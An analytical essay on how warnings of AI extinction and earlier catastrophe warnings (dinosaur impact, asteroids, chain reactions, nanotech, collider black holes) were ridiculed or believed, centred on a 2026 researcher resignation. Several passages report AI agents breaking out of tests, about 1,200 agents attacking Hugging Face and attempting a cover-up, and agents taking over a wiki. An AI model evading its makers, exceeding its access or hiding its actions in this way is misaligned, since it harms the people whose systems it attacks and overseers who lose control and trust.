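
He thought many of his colleagues at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it but thought they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he told CNN current models posed no risk of extinction. He feared a system that improved itself faster than people could supervise it. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could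 be out of control by the end of 2027.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and gave the estimate of more than 10 per cent that Philip Ball later complained about. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. Within days, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* listed nine current and former insiders who had spoken up, including Coxon, and asked what had taken them so long.

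Bilal Chughtai, who had left Google DeepMind in July, then wrote that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent it might be running out. On the Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed.

### What the testimony shows about silence

The best evidence that staff had been speaking more freely in private is a group chat that *New York Times* reporters saw. In it, one Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's comments, "It's what we've all been saying" (Isaac and Conger, in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*). Another wrote that he had taken the group chat public, and that this was a good thing. The chat supports Coxon's account of what executives say in private, though that account is hearsay and he had just left one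 of the companies he was criticising.

Some of the supposed secret was already public, though. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent and Musk had gone as high as 20. Amodei had told Axios the year before that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". His number is higher than Hubinger's minimum, but his phrase is less specific than "kill all humans". People may have used softer words in public even when the probabilities they gave were no lower.

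Altman is a clearer example. In a 2015 blog post, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. At a hearing in May 2023, a senator read him that line and suggested he might have had jobs in mind. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, told the committee he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear. Altman then said he feared the industry could cause significant harm to the world, which is much vaguer than what he had written in 2015.

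It is unclear whether he was avoiding ridicule. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* argues that Altman and other worried executives began to play down extinction as their companies grew and came under pressure from investors and regulators. Employees have had their own reasons for silence. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made departing staff promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned, a policy it then dropped. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, one of the nine on Zeteo's list, said that speaking up might "get me into (more) trouble", which sounds more like a worry about an employer than about ridicule.

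In this testimony, only Coxon's phrase "to sound sensible" points specifically to ridicule, and even that could describe experts who choose words the public will understand. Axios suggests that inside a laboratory, a 10 per cent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas passengers who heard the same figure from an aircraft maker would refuse to board. Testimony also comes only from people who eventually spoke. An anonymous survey would give a much better measure of how often ridicule was responsible if it asked researchers whether they had ever kept a worry to themselves and listed contracts, careers and mockery as separate reasons.

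### The colleagues who laughed

The BBC spoke to several other people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and some responded to the latest warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa" (Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an account of the report in Albanian).

They also gave reasons, saying that claims of extinction tended to rest on very hypothetical scenarios without concrete evidence. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the new fear was exaggerated because it came with so few details. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that ended in people's deaths. He was rebutting a premise, although the core argument depends only on the claim that models might pursue such goals.

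Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding a safety research company, explained the jokes differently. He said that people in the industry had discussed the idea for years and hadn't woken up the previous week thinking that AI would kill everyone. If he is right, some people were laughing at the public's surprise, and they could have done so while agreeing with Hubinger. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into in July, joked too. It briefly posted a document telling AI agents that there was no need to hack it and that they should get their high scores somewhere else.

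The lack of detail also drew more serious criticism. Fortune (2026) quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that this would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on anyone, because he had revealed nothing about the companies that wasn't already public.

How fair this criticism is depends on which of Coxon's claims it addresses. He said that his colleagues were afraid, and their replies supported that. He also said that the companies were behaving irresponsibly, and Lorenz was right to ask for examples. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried about what pressure to win would do. For the claim that AI could kill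 everyone, he offered little beyond his own judgement and that of his colleagues. He later admitted that he needed to get better at explaining how it would happen, and said that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey.

### Why this warning spread

Coxon was neither the first nor the most eminent person to resign with a warning. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) places his departure after at least four other notable exits or mass statements since 2023. Jan Leike, who had led part of OpenAI's safety research, left the company in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Two conditions had changed considerably by the time Coxon posted.

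| Resignation | Views on X | AI agents breaking out of tests | American opinion of data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Before the incidents of 2026 | Hardly an issue |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | Before the July incidents | Turning against them |
| Coxon, September 2026 | More than 100 million within days | Several since July | Majority opposed |

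The view counts are only a rough guide because X can count the same person more than once. Some headlines wrongly treated 100 million views as 100 million people. Still, a gap of sixteen times or more is too large for repeat views to explain.

The agent incidents are the most natural explanation. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* calls 2026 a "cockroach summer", because after one AI system escaped, more kept turning up. Independent researchers reported in late August that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack and the attempted cover-up. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-outs of their own, and the weekend before Coxon resigned, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki. Readers who had followed this news could picture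 a machine evading its makers without relying on films.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on electricity bills. Polls by several organisations showed opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll both found at least 71 per cent of respondents opposed to a data centre in their own area, more than opposed a nuclear plant. People who already resented the industry may have been more willing to believe that it was endangering them. This would explain the size of the audience, but it has no bearing on whether the warning was right.

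Mathematics is a weaker candidate. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the day Coxon resigned, as Live Science reported, and the proof may have made his claim that AI would soon "revolutionize any field overnight" sound less like boasting. But his posts reached their enormous audience within a day or so, before most people could have heard of the proof, and the press coverage focused on the hacking. Earlier mathematical results may have mattered more to researchers than to the public.

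Seniority can't explain the effect of Coxon's warning, since he had been at Anthropic for only four months. But he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, which made it hard to accuse him of promoting the company's stock. Axios wrote that his warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it. Hubinger's reply gave a newcomer's opinion the support of the person in charge of the relevant research, though many people took it for a blunder or for marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. In Granovetter's model, Hubinger is the second speaker, who determines whether others follow.

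For months, other people had been making it easier to speak out. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. (Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* gives the number as more than 1,300.) Hours before Coxon's posts, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

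Luck may have played a part too. Lichtenberg describes two kinds of cascade. In an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. In an information cascade, people sensibly copy one another. Suppose each reader's own judgement of a warning is right 60 per cent of the time, and the first two readers both endorse it on their own judgement. If the third reader thinks it is wrong, the two endorsements outweigh that opinion, and the warning still has a 60 per cent chance of being right. So the third reader endorses it too. Every later reader faces the same calculation, so a million endorsements may contain no more information than the first two.

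Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and ridicule can spread the same way. If the first few people in a field laughed at an idea and thousands of others copied them, the number of people laughing was also very weak evidence that the idea was wrong.

Nobody can say how much each cause contributed, because there is only one big success and a handful of earlier warnings to compare it with. The incidents, the resentment of data centres and the July letter also all came within the same few months. Sharma's small audience suggests only that a resignation and a frightening sentence weren't enough in February.

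### Scepticism as a political tool

Eight years earlier, Seth Baum, who directs a think tank on global catastrophic risks, had considered how people might use doubts about superintelligence for political ends. Baum called scepticism "politicized" when people voice it in public to achieve something other than a better understanding of the subject. He drew on the example of the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted the idea that the science linking smoking to cancer was unsettled, so that governments would hold off regulating cigarettes. Companies later did the same for fossil fuels and some industrial chemicals.

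Baum gave three reasons why superintelligence might be next. Large corporations could profit from building it and would want to avoid regulation. They wouldn't have to invent doubts, because many honest sceptics had already raised them. Since nobody has built a superintelligence, the uncertainty could also last a long time.

He also said that AI researchers might dismiss superintelligence to protect their field's reputation. The field had made grand promises before and lost funding when it didn't meet them. Britain's Science Research Council, for example, slashed its funding for AI after a critical report in 1973. Researchers who remember such episodes have a reason to laugh at grand predictions even if no company pays them to.

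In 2018 Baum found hints that skepticism about superintelligence was being used politically, but no organised campaign. Most of the argument was civil. Oren Etzioni had included a quotation comparing Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump in an article, but apologised in a postscript. Of 45 projects then trying to build artificial general intelligence, only two dismissed concerns about its risks. Baum pointed out that a project's parent company could still dismiss them, as ExxonMobil had run publicity casting doubt on climate change while its own scientists confirmed it.

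The events of September 2026 only partly fit this. The heads of three leading AI companies publicly called for a slower pace, which no tobacco executive ever did for cigarettes. The flattest denial came from Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips that AI runs on. He told CBS News that there was a "0 per cent chance" of AI ending humanity by 2030 and that scaring people was irresponsible, according to Forbes' *Umjetna inteligencija neće nas sve ubiti*. Huang has an obvious financial interest, but he also argues that an agent that misbehaves hasn't been tested enough, just like a faulty car or aircraft engine. That is a reason to test AI properly, but not to put the risk at zero, particularly after a summer in which the tests themselves failed.

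On 14 September, President Trump used the word "hoax", but accounts differ on what he meant. The Associated Press reported that he called the risks of AI a hoax, while Abraham and Kalia (2026), in *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’*, say that he was describing the industry's call for regulation. The second version is closer to Andrew Ng's charge that companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that suit them. Someone could hold that view and still think AI is quite dangerous. Trump also told reporters that AI would be "more good than bad".

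In two reported remarks that November, he no longer laughed at the danger, but he kept the policy that his laughter had supported. Early in the month, Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

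Baum seems to have been right that scepticism would help opponents of regulation, but may have overestimated how much they would need it. Companies can admit the danger and still resist particular laws. Much of the technology industry opposed California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks. A couple of weeks before Coxon resigned, Altman, Musk, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg took part in a meeting in North Carolina where American officials urged other governments to take a "hands off" approach to AI.

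His definition is also hard to apply because it depends on what people intend, which outsiders can rarely see. A sceptic who campaigns against a law out of honest conviction would count as politicized, and so would many warnings under the same test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Coxon urged other researchers to use the moment to "call for different conditions", which plainly aims at more than understanding. The tobacco companies' real offence was to deny in public what they knew in private. Coxon's complaint about executives is serious by that standard, though he accuses them of playing down the danger, while AI companies are more often accused of exaggerating it.

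### The sceptics' complaint

Some critics say that by 2026 it was the sceptics who were being pushed aside. Emily Bender made this kind of complaint when she objected to how the news that month had presented certain people as experts, and Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who writes about AI, has made a similar one. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had more reason than most to be alarmed, since his company was the one attacked. But he rejected Coxon's phrase about gambling with lives and asked for a wider range of experts in the debate.

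Some coverage disparages people who doubt the warnings. The Nation called them "deniers" in a headline, using the word Roman Yampolskiy had borrowed from arguments about the climate, and said their time had run out. This treats disagreement as a failing, much as sceptics do when they call the warnings "science fiction".

Scepticism was easy to find, however, and the president and the head of Nvidia shared it. The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* quotes a *Washington Post* editorial arguing that people who work on AI have no "special knowledge" of machines that don't exist yet. It also quotes Thomas Claburn of The Register, who thought a "Skynet scenario" would take "monumental human stupidity". In Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who sits on an OpenAI council that advises on risk, calls the arguments "sci-fi" that appeals to "a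 certain childish style of thinking" and helps laboratories recruit.

But Bender isn't on the same side as Huang. She thinks AI products are harmful and much less capable than their makers say. Her position is left out of a report that sets a frightened researcher against a confident chief executive, both of whom work in the industry and say its products are extraordinarily powerful. Her complaint is more convincing when applied to critics outside the industry than to sceptics in general.

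Doubters inside the companies may also be reluctant to speak openly. The former OpenAI employee who thought the fear exaggerated is unnamed in Mesazhi's account, while Hubinger and Marks commented under their own names, though there could be many reasons for that. But Coxon told *Wired* that people at Anthropic commonly called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". Someone there who found such talk overblown might well hesitate to say so, for the same reason a worried researcher would have hesitated ten years earlier. If so, the replies to Coxon would overstate how far his colleagues agreed with him.

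## How scientists received earlier warnings from outside their fields

Scientists ridiculed outsiders long before AI companies existed. In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber complained in *Science* that scholars had studied religious and ideological resistance to discoveries but had hardly looked at resistance by scientists themselves.

Some causes on Barber's list are beliefs. A scientist may hold a theory that conflicts with a new one, object to the new one on religious grounds, or have firm ideas about method that count against it. Lord Kelvin distrusted Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism because he couldn't make a mechanical model of it. Other causes are social. Scientists tend to discount people who have little standing, work in another speciality or belong to a rival school, and older scientists tend to resist younger ones. Physicians treated Louis Pasteur's germ theory as a chemist's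 intrusion into medicine. A committee once rejected a paper that had lost its author's name, taking the writer for a crank, then found merit in it after learning that he was Lord Rayleigh.

*Obstructions to new ideas*, a set of slides on Barber's paper, adds the hypothesis that a scientist's picture of the field matures by about age 30, much as a first language does, so later ideas nearly always fall outside it.

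Barber was writing about discoveries, so the rejected ideas in his examples all turned out to be right. His examples show why scientists sometimes reject good ideas, but a scientist who rejects a bad idea may have the same prejudices. Judging how much weight to give an expert's scorn also requires cases in which the rejected idea was wrong.

### Luis Alvarez and the palaeontologists

In June 1980 the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two nuclear chemists published a new explanation for the extinction of the dinosaurs. They had found far more iridium than expected in the thin layer of clay that marks the end of the dinosaurs' age. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, and they concluded that a mountain-sized object had hit the Earth and killed most of the species then alive. Alvarez later set out the case for physicists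 in *Mass extinctions caused by large bolide impacts*. The palaeontologist Leo Hickey told Time that he first took the idea for one of Walter's practical jokes.

Most vertebrate paleontologists came to accept that something had hit the Earth, but not that the impact alone had killed the dinosaurs. Brysse (2003), in *‘Off-Limits to No One’?*, collected several polls on the question and added another.

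| Poll | Who answered | Blamed the impact | Accepted the impact but blamed other causes, alone or as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 627 palaeontologists and other earth scientists in several countries | 16% | 31% |
| 1985 | 118 people at a meeting on fossil vertebrates | 4% | 43% |
| 1996 | 12 palaeontologists in Washington | 6 people | 4 people |
| 2002–03 | 25 vertebrate palaeontologists online | 20% | 72% |

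The polls used different questions and respondents, and most people at the 1985 meeting didn't answer. Even so, the results suggest that specialists moved towards Alvarez's view slowly and only part of the way. In Brysse's own small poll, support for the impact as the sole cause was higher among students, as the hypothesis about age predicts.

Part of the resistance was territorial. The palaeontologist Steven Stanley admitted to a "chauvinistic impulse" to show that astronomers had no simple answers to complex geological problems. But the palaeontologists also had evidence. David Archibald compared the survival of 12 groups of vertebrates with what each theory predicted. Shrinking seas and broken-up habitats fitted 11 of the groups, while an impact and volcanic eruptions together fitted five. Peter Sheehan and David Fastovsky reanalysed similar fossils and found that 90 per cent of freshwater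 species had survived but only 12 per cent of land species. They thought this pattern fitted an impact that stopped plants from growing, because many freshwater animals live on dead matter that rivers carry.

The palaeontologists thought fossils should settle the dispute, but there were too few fossils to do so. Dale Russell, who sided with Alvarez, pointed out that 311 skeletal fragments had been found worldwide from the last nine million years of the dinosaurs' age. William Clemens, a leading opponent, conceded that no one could tell from the fossil record whether a disaster had lasted a century or thousands of years.

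In this dispute the outsider did much of the mocking. Alvarez told the *New York Times* that palaeontologists were "not very good scientists" and "more like stamp collectors". Behind the Black's *The on-going vicious debate over dinosaur extinction* quotes these remarks from an article in *The Atlantic*. Brysse cites complaints that doubters had trouble getting papers published, winning grants and even finding jobs. Most colleagues shunned one doubter, the geologist Gerta Keller, for blaming volcanoes, according to a passage from the *Atlantic* article quoted in Language Log's *Science Wars*.

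The sociologist Elisabeth Clemens blamed the press for some of this. In her account, the debate grew out of a popular question, "What suddenly killed the dinosaurs?" The word "suddenly" favored Alvarez's side before anyone had considered the fossil evidence.

In 1991 geologists identified a buried crater of the right age, about 180 kilometres wide, at Chicxulub in Mexico, and few people doubted the impact after that. Scientists argued about its effects for much longer, partly because huge eruptions in India had happened at about the same time. Quanta Magazine's *A Rapid End Strikes the Dinosaur Extinction Debate* (2020) describes how a team led by Pincelli Hull, who studies fossil plankton, reported that year that most of the volcanic gas had escaped well before the extinction. That left the asteroid as the most likely main cause, so Alvarez seems to have been right about the dinosaurs. But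 the palaeontologists were also right that proving an impact didn't prove what it had killed, and calling them stamp collectors didn't supply the missing evidence.

### The "giggle factor"

American astronomers warned that if an asteroid had once wiped out most species, another might do the same to people. They met with what they called "the giggle factor", a tendency to snicker at asteroid warnings as if they came from Chicken Little (Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*).

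A commentator in MIT Technology Review wrote that such stories "make good copy, but they are hardly science", and supported this by pointing out that nobody in recorded history had demonstrably died from a falling asteroid or comet. The lack of recorded deaths is weak evidence about rare disasters. If an asteroid big enough to kill 1.5 billion people arrived roughly once every 500,000 years, deaths would average 3,000 a year, but the chance that 5,000 years of written history would include such an impact would be only about 1 per cent.

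Other critics asked who stood to gain from warnings about asteroids. In 1999 a writer in Times Higher Education called the search for dangerous asteroids a "useful wheeze" for getting more money into research on the solar system, and wondered whether plans to deflect them would mainly help arms makers. Astronomers who promoted the danger met repeatedly with scientists from America's missile defence programme, and Mellor (2007) argues in *Colliding Worlds* that the astronomers' stories of rescue by technology helped to make weapons in space seem legitimate. This is a serious criticism of the proposed remedy, but it is not evidence about how likely an impact is.

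Attitudes changed in the 1990s. *The Public Impact of Impacts*, an analysis of some 1,500 newspaper articles on the death of the dinosaurs, identifies 1991 to 1995 as the critical period and gives an important role to Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9, which crashed into Jupiter in 1994. The comet let people watch an impact happen, but it may not fully explain the change, because geologists identified the Chicxulub crater in the same period.

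In 1995 NASA promised Congress that it would identify every potentially dangerous object by 2005. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that it soon fell years behind, largely because it was spending only $2 million a year. According to BBC Science Focus' *The sky is falling*, astronomers have since located 90 to 95 per cent of asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and none of those found will hit the Earth for at least a century. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

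Experts now respond to even a specific asteroid warning with little ridicule. The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth briefly rose above 1 per cent. Astronomers published the figure and kept measuring, and by March 2025 the estimate had fallen to about 0.001 per cent, according to Milligan (2025) in *Why we are so scared of space*. People who had laughed at the danger could say that no large asteroid was coming soon after all, but they couldn't have known that before somebody looked.

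### What Rutherford and Szilard knew in 1933

Stuart Russell recounts that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the day after Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". BBC's *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb* points out that Szilard told the story in two versions that disagree on the timing, so the next-day detail is uncertain.

Rutherford also had better reasons than the story suggests. He was discussing reactions set off by firing protons at atoms, which used far more energy than they released. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, compares getting power that way to fueling an engine with antimatter made at a particle accelerator, and calls his remark perfectly reasonable in context. But Rutherford also said that people were not likely ever to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use, which was a broader claim than his arguments about proton beams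 could support.

Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared people might release the energy before they had learned to live in peace.

Szilard was a physicist but had never worked on the nucleus. He thought that if an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough lump of it would sustain a growing reaction. He had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and he assigned his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. By his own account, he couldn't interest other physicists. Patrick Blackett told him that nobody in England would pay for anything so fantastic, though perhaps the Russians might. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise £2,000 for experiments and failed.

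On his blog, Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein examines Szilard's patent as a physicist of the time would have read it. Much of it describes a chain reaction in which carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth, with the help of "dineutrons", pairs of neutrons that nobody had observed. That reaction wouldn't grow. Szilard also proposed a growing reaction that used beryllium, but it would have consumed energy instead of releasing it. He had no evidence that any element behaved as he needed, and he mentioned uranium without proposing it as a fuel. Wellerstein concludes that it would have been "completely reasonable" to dismiss the patent in 1934 or 1935.

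In late 1938, chemists in Berlin split uranium, which gave Szilard the reaction he had been missing. He was ready for the discovery because he had already worked out what a chain reaction would need, but other physicists still had doubts. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Isidor Rabi asked him about the possibility of a chain reaction. When pressed, Fermi said it was a remote possibility, by which he meant 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent isn't remote if people might die of it.

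Fermi's one-word dismissal had an estimate behind it that he and Rabi could discuss. They agreed on the number but disagreed about whether it was small. In December 1942, nine years after Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", Fermi himself ran the first self-sustaining reactor (Wattenberg, 1993, *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*).

### Drexler, Smalley and tiny machines

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler predicted "assemblers", machines that would build almost anything by putting molecules in place one at a time. He also warned that assemblers that could copy themselves might spread out of control and consume living things. People called this the "grey goo" problem. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy brought the danger to a much larger audience in *Wired*.

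Richard Smalley, a chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, responded in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He argued that a machine controlling every atom in a chemical reaction would need more tiny fingers than could fit in the space, and that the atoms would stick to them. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes his conclusion that the job would take "magic fingers".

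Drexler replied that he had never proposed a finger for every atom. He pointed out that living cells already build complicated molecules with enzymes, which bring two molecules together so that they react. Smalley answered in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003 that enzymes need water and can't make things like steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said that his machines would work without water, and that Smalley was still refuting a design Drexler had never proposed. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his supporters of having "scared our children".

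Drexler and Smalley also each thought the other was endangering public support for the field. The Foresight Institute says that Smalley attacked Drexler's idea because he feared Joy's article would threaten government funding. This explanation comes from Drexler's side and addresses Smalley's motives rather than his objections, but money was certainly at stake. The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that American politicians funded nanotechnology thinking they were paying for Drexler's molecular factories, while much of the industry was selling products such as stain-resistant trousers.

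Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, studied the 2003 exchange as a contest over who could speak for nanotechnology. They argue that magazines written by and for people around science reduced a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposing views, each represented by one man. Readers could conclude that assemblers were either imminent or impossible. Kaplan and Radin also stress that the answer affected laws and funding, which gave both men a reason to argue about status as well as chemistry.

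The New Atlantis said that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler since he published his technical arguments in 1992, but the lack of a refutation didn't show that his machines would work. In 2006 a committee of America's National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would achieve, and recommended experiments. Nobody has built a self-copying assembler in the 40 years since Drexler's book. This could be because Smalley was right or because hardly anyone seriously tried. By 2004 Drexler was arguing that molecular factories wouldn't need free-roaming machines that copied themselves, so he no longer considered grey goo the main danger.

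### Black holes under Geneva

Particle colliders smash atoms or parts of atoms together at close to the speed of light. In 1999 Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer, asked in a letter to *Scientific American* whether a new collider on Long Island might create a black hole. In 2008 he sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, but the court dismissed the case. Many physicists were openly scornful, and Brian Cox used a vulgar word for anyone who thought the machine would destroy the world.

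Unlike most people who ridicule a warning, the physicists also wrote safety reports. Their simplest argument was that particles from space hit the Moon and the stars all the time, many with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying them.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what such a report can prove. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

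P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report's figure is only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose there is also a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a one in a million chance of catastrophe, which is almost all of the total risk and about a thousand times the report's figure.

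Serious flaws in scientific arguments are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would deserve retraction if every journal received the scrutiny that the best ones do. One analysis behind the Long Island collider's safety report took about 30 steps to reach its conclusion. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. Even if colliders or cosmic rays could destroy planets, anyone considering the question would be on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and calculated a risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original limit, which suggests the collider had been safe despite the flaw in the argument.

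Physicists responded better to warnings that the LHC might create dangerous black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have become trapped in the Earth long ago, yet the Earth has survived. If they were both stable and uncharged, either they would take longer to destroy the Earth than its remaining lifetime, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see.

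Ord and colleagues praised this structure but didn't think the report settled the question. An accident that killed everyone then alive would have caused 6.5 billion deaths. If the chance of a flaw in the report was one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent to keep expected deaths below 1,000. They said that nobody had a good basis for estimating that second probability. A physicist could reasonably answer that a mistake in a paper about black holes doesn't make black holes likely, but both sides would then be guessing at the chance of disaster given a flaw.

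Physicists avoided publishing a probability of disaster from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). In a talk at Oxford, however, Mangano spoke of a probability below one in 10^40. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence. The LHC has run for years without harm, but this can't show who was right, because it would almost certainly have done so even if the risk had been one in a million.

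The formula also lowers the risk estimates in confident warnings, because doubt about an argument moves extreme estimates, high or low, towards the middle. Suppose an argument implies that superintelligence is 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, but the argument has only an even chance of being sound, and the risk would be 5 per cent if it isn't. The overall risk is then 52 per cent.

### Catastrophes that did not come

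The physicists at Los Alamos could joke about setting fire to the atmosphere because they had already calculated the risk and found the result reassuring. According to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, Fermi offered his colleagues a bet on whether the first atomic test would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. The article credits the reassuring result to Hans Bethe.

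Bethe was right, but the same laboratory was badly wrong about the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which Ord and colleagues describe. The designers expected an explosion equal to between 4 and 8 million tonnes of TNT, but got 15 million because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

The worry about the atmosphere came from insiders, so a better example of an outsider's false alarm is *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who studied butterflies, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Food production grew faster than he expected, partly because of the wheat Norman Borlaug bred, and famine on that scale didn't happen. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet him that five metals would get cheaper over the next ten years, and won. Yet the public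 hadn't laughed at Ehrlich, who sold millions of books and became a regular guest on America's most popular late-night television show.

*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay in Palladium, includes overpopulation in a long list of predicted technological apocalypses that failed to arrive, along with nuclear war, pollution and global warming. Artificial intelligence is the latest on the list. The essay dates the first popular fear of this kind to the years after the First World War, when writers everywhere began to worry that new weapons would end civilisation. Earlier worries, such as Victorian Britain running out of coal, had stayed among intellectuals. The essay says each prediction needs to be judged on its own reasoning, but argues that the number of them suggests a common cause.

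Like the record of failed religious prophecies, this is a fair reason to begin with a low estimate, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If five independent disasters each had a 10 per cent chance of happening, there would still be a 59 per cent chance that none of them happened. The run of luck would become surprising by the usual 5 per cent standard only after about 29 such escapes. The risks from nuclear war and global warming also haven't passed. And nobody could write an essay listing a prediction of human extinction that came true, the same difficulty Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider report.

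Some of the early predictions were also partly right. Palladium credits people who foresaw the bombing of cities, even though they overestimated what it would achieve.

### Why the vindicated outsider is famous

People who feel ignored often cite Szilard, but few mention Immanuel Velikovsky, a psychiatrist who argued in a 1950 bestseller that Venus had nearly collided with the Earth in biblical times. Astronomers ridiculed him, and they were right. Most outsiders who were mistaken are forgotten, because their stories lack the hero and moral of one in which an outsider proves the experts wrong.

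This selection effect can completely distort the record. Imagine 1,000 ridiculed warnings, of which 20 are true. People go on retelling 15 of the true ones and only 10 of the false ones. Anyone who learned from the famous cases would think that 60 per cent of ridiculed warnings come true, when the real figure is 2 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

Wellerstein writes that after the discovery of fission, readers could pick out the correct parts of Szilard's patent and ignore its errors about dineutrons.

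Lists of false alarms can be just as selective, so their entries need checking. In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 environmental and health warnings that critics had called false alarms and judged only four to be clearly false. Most of the others involved real risks or open questions. The agency favours precaution, and the cases were mostly about chemicals, food and disease, so the result provides little evidence about warnings of the end of the world.

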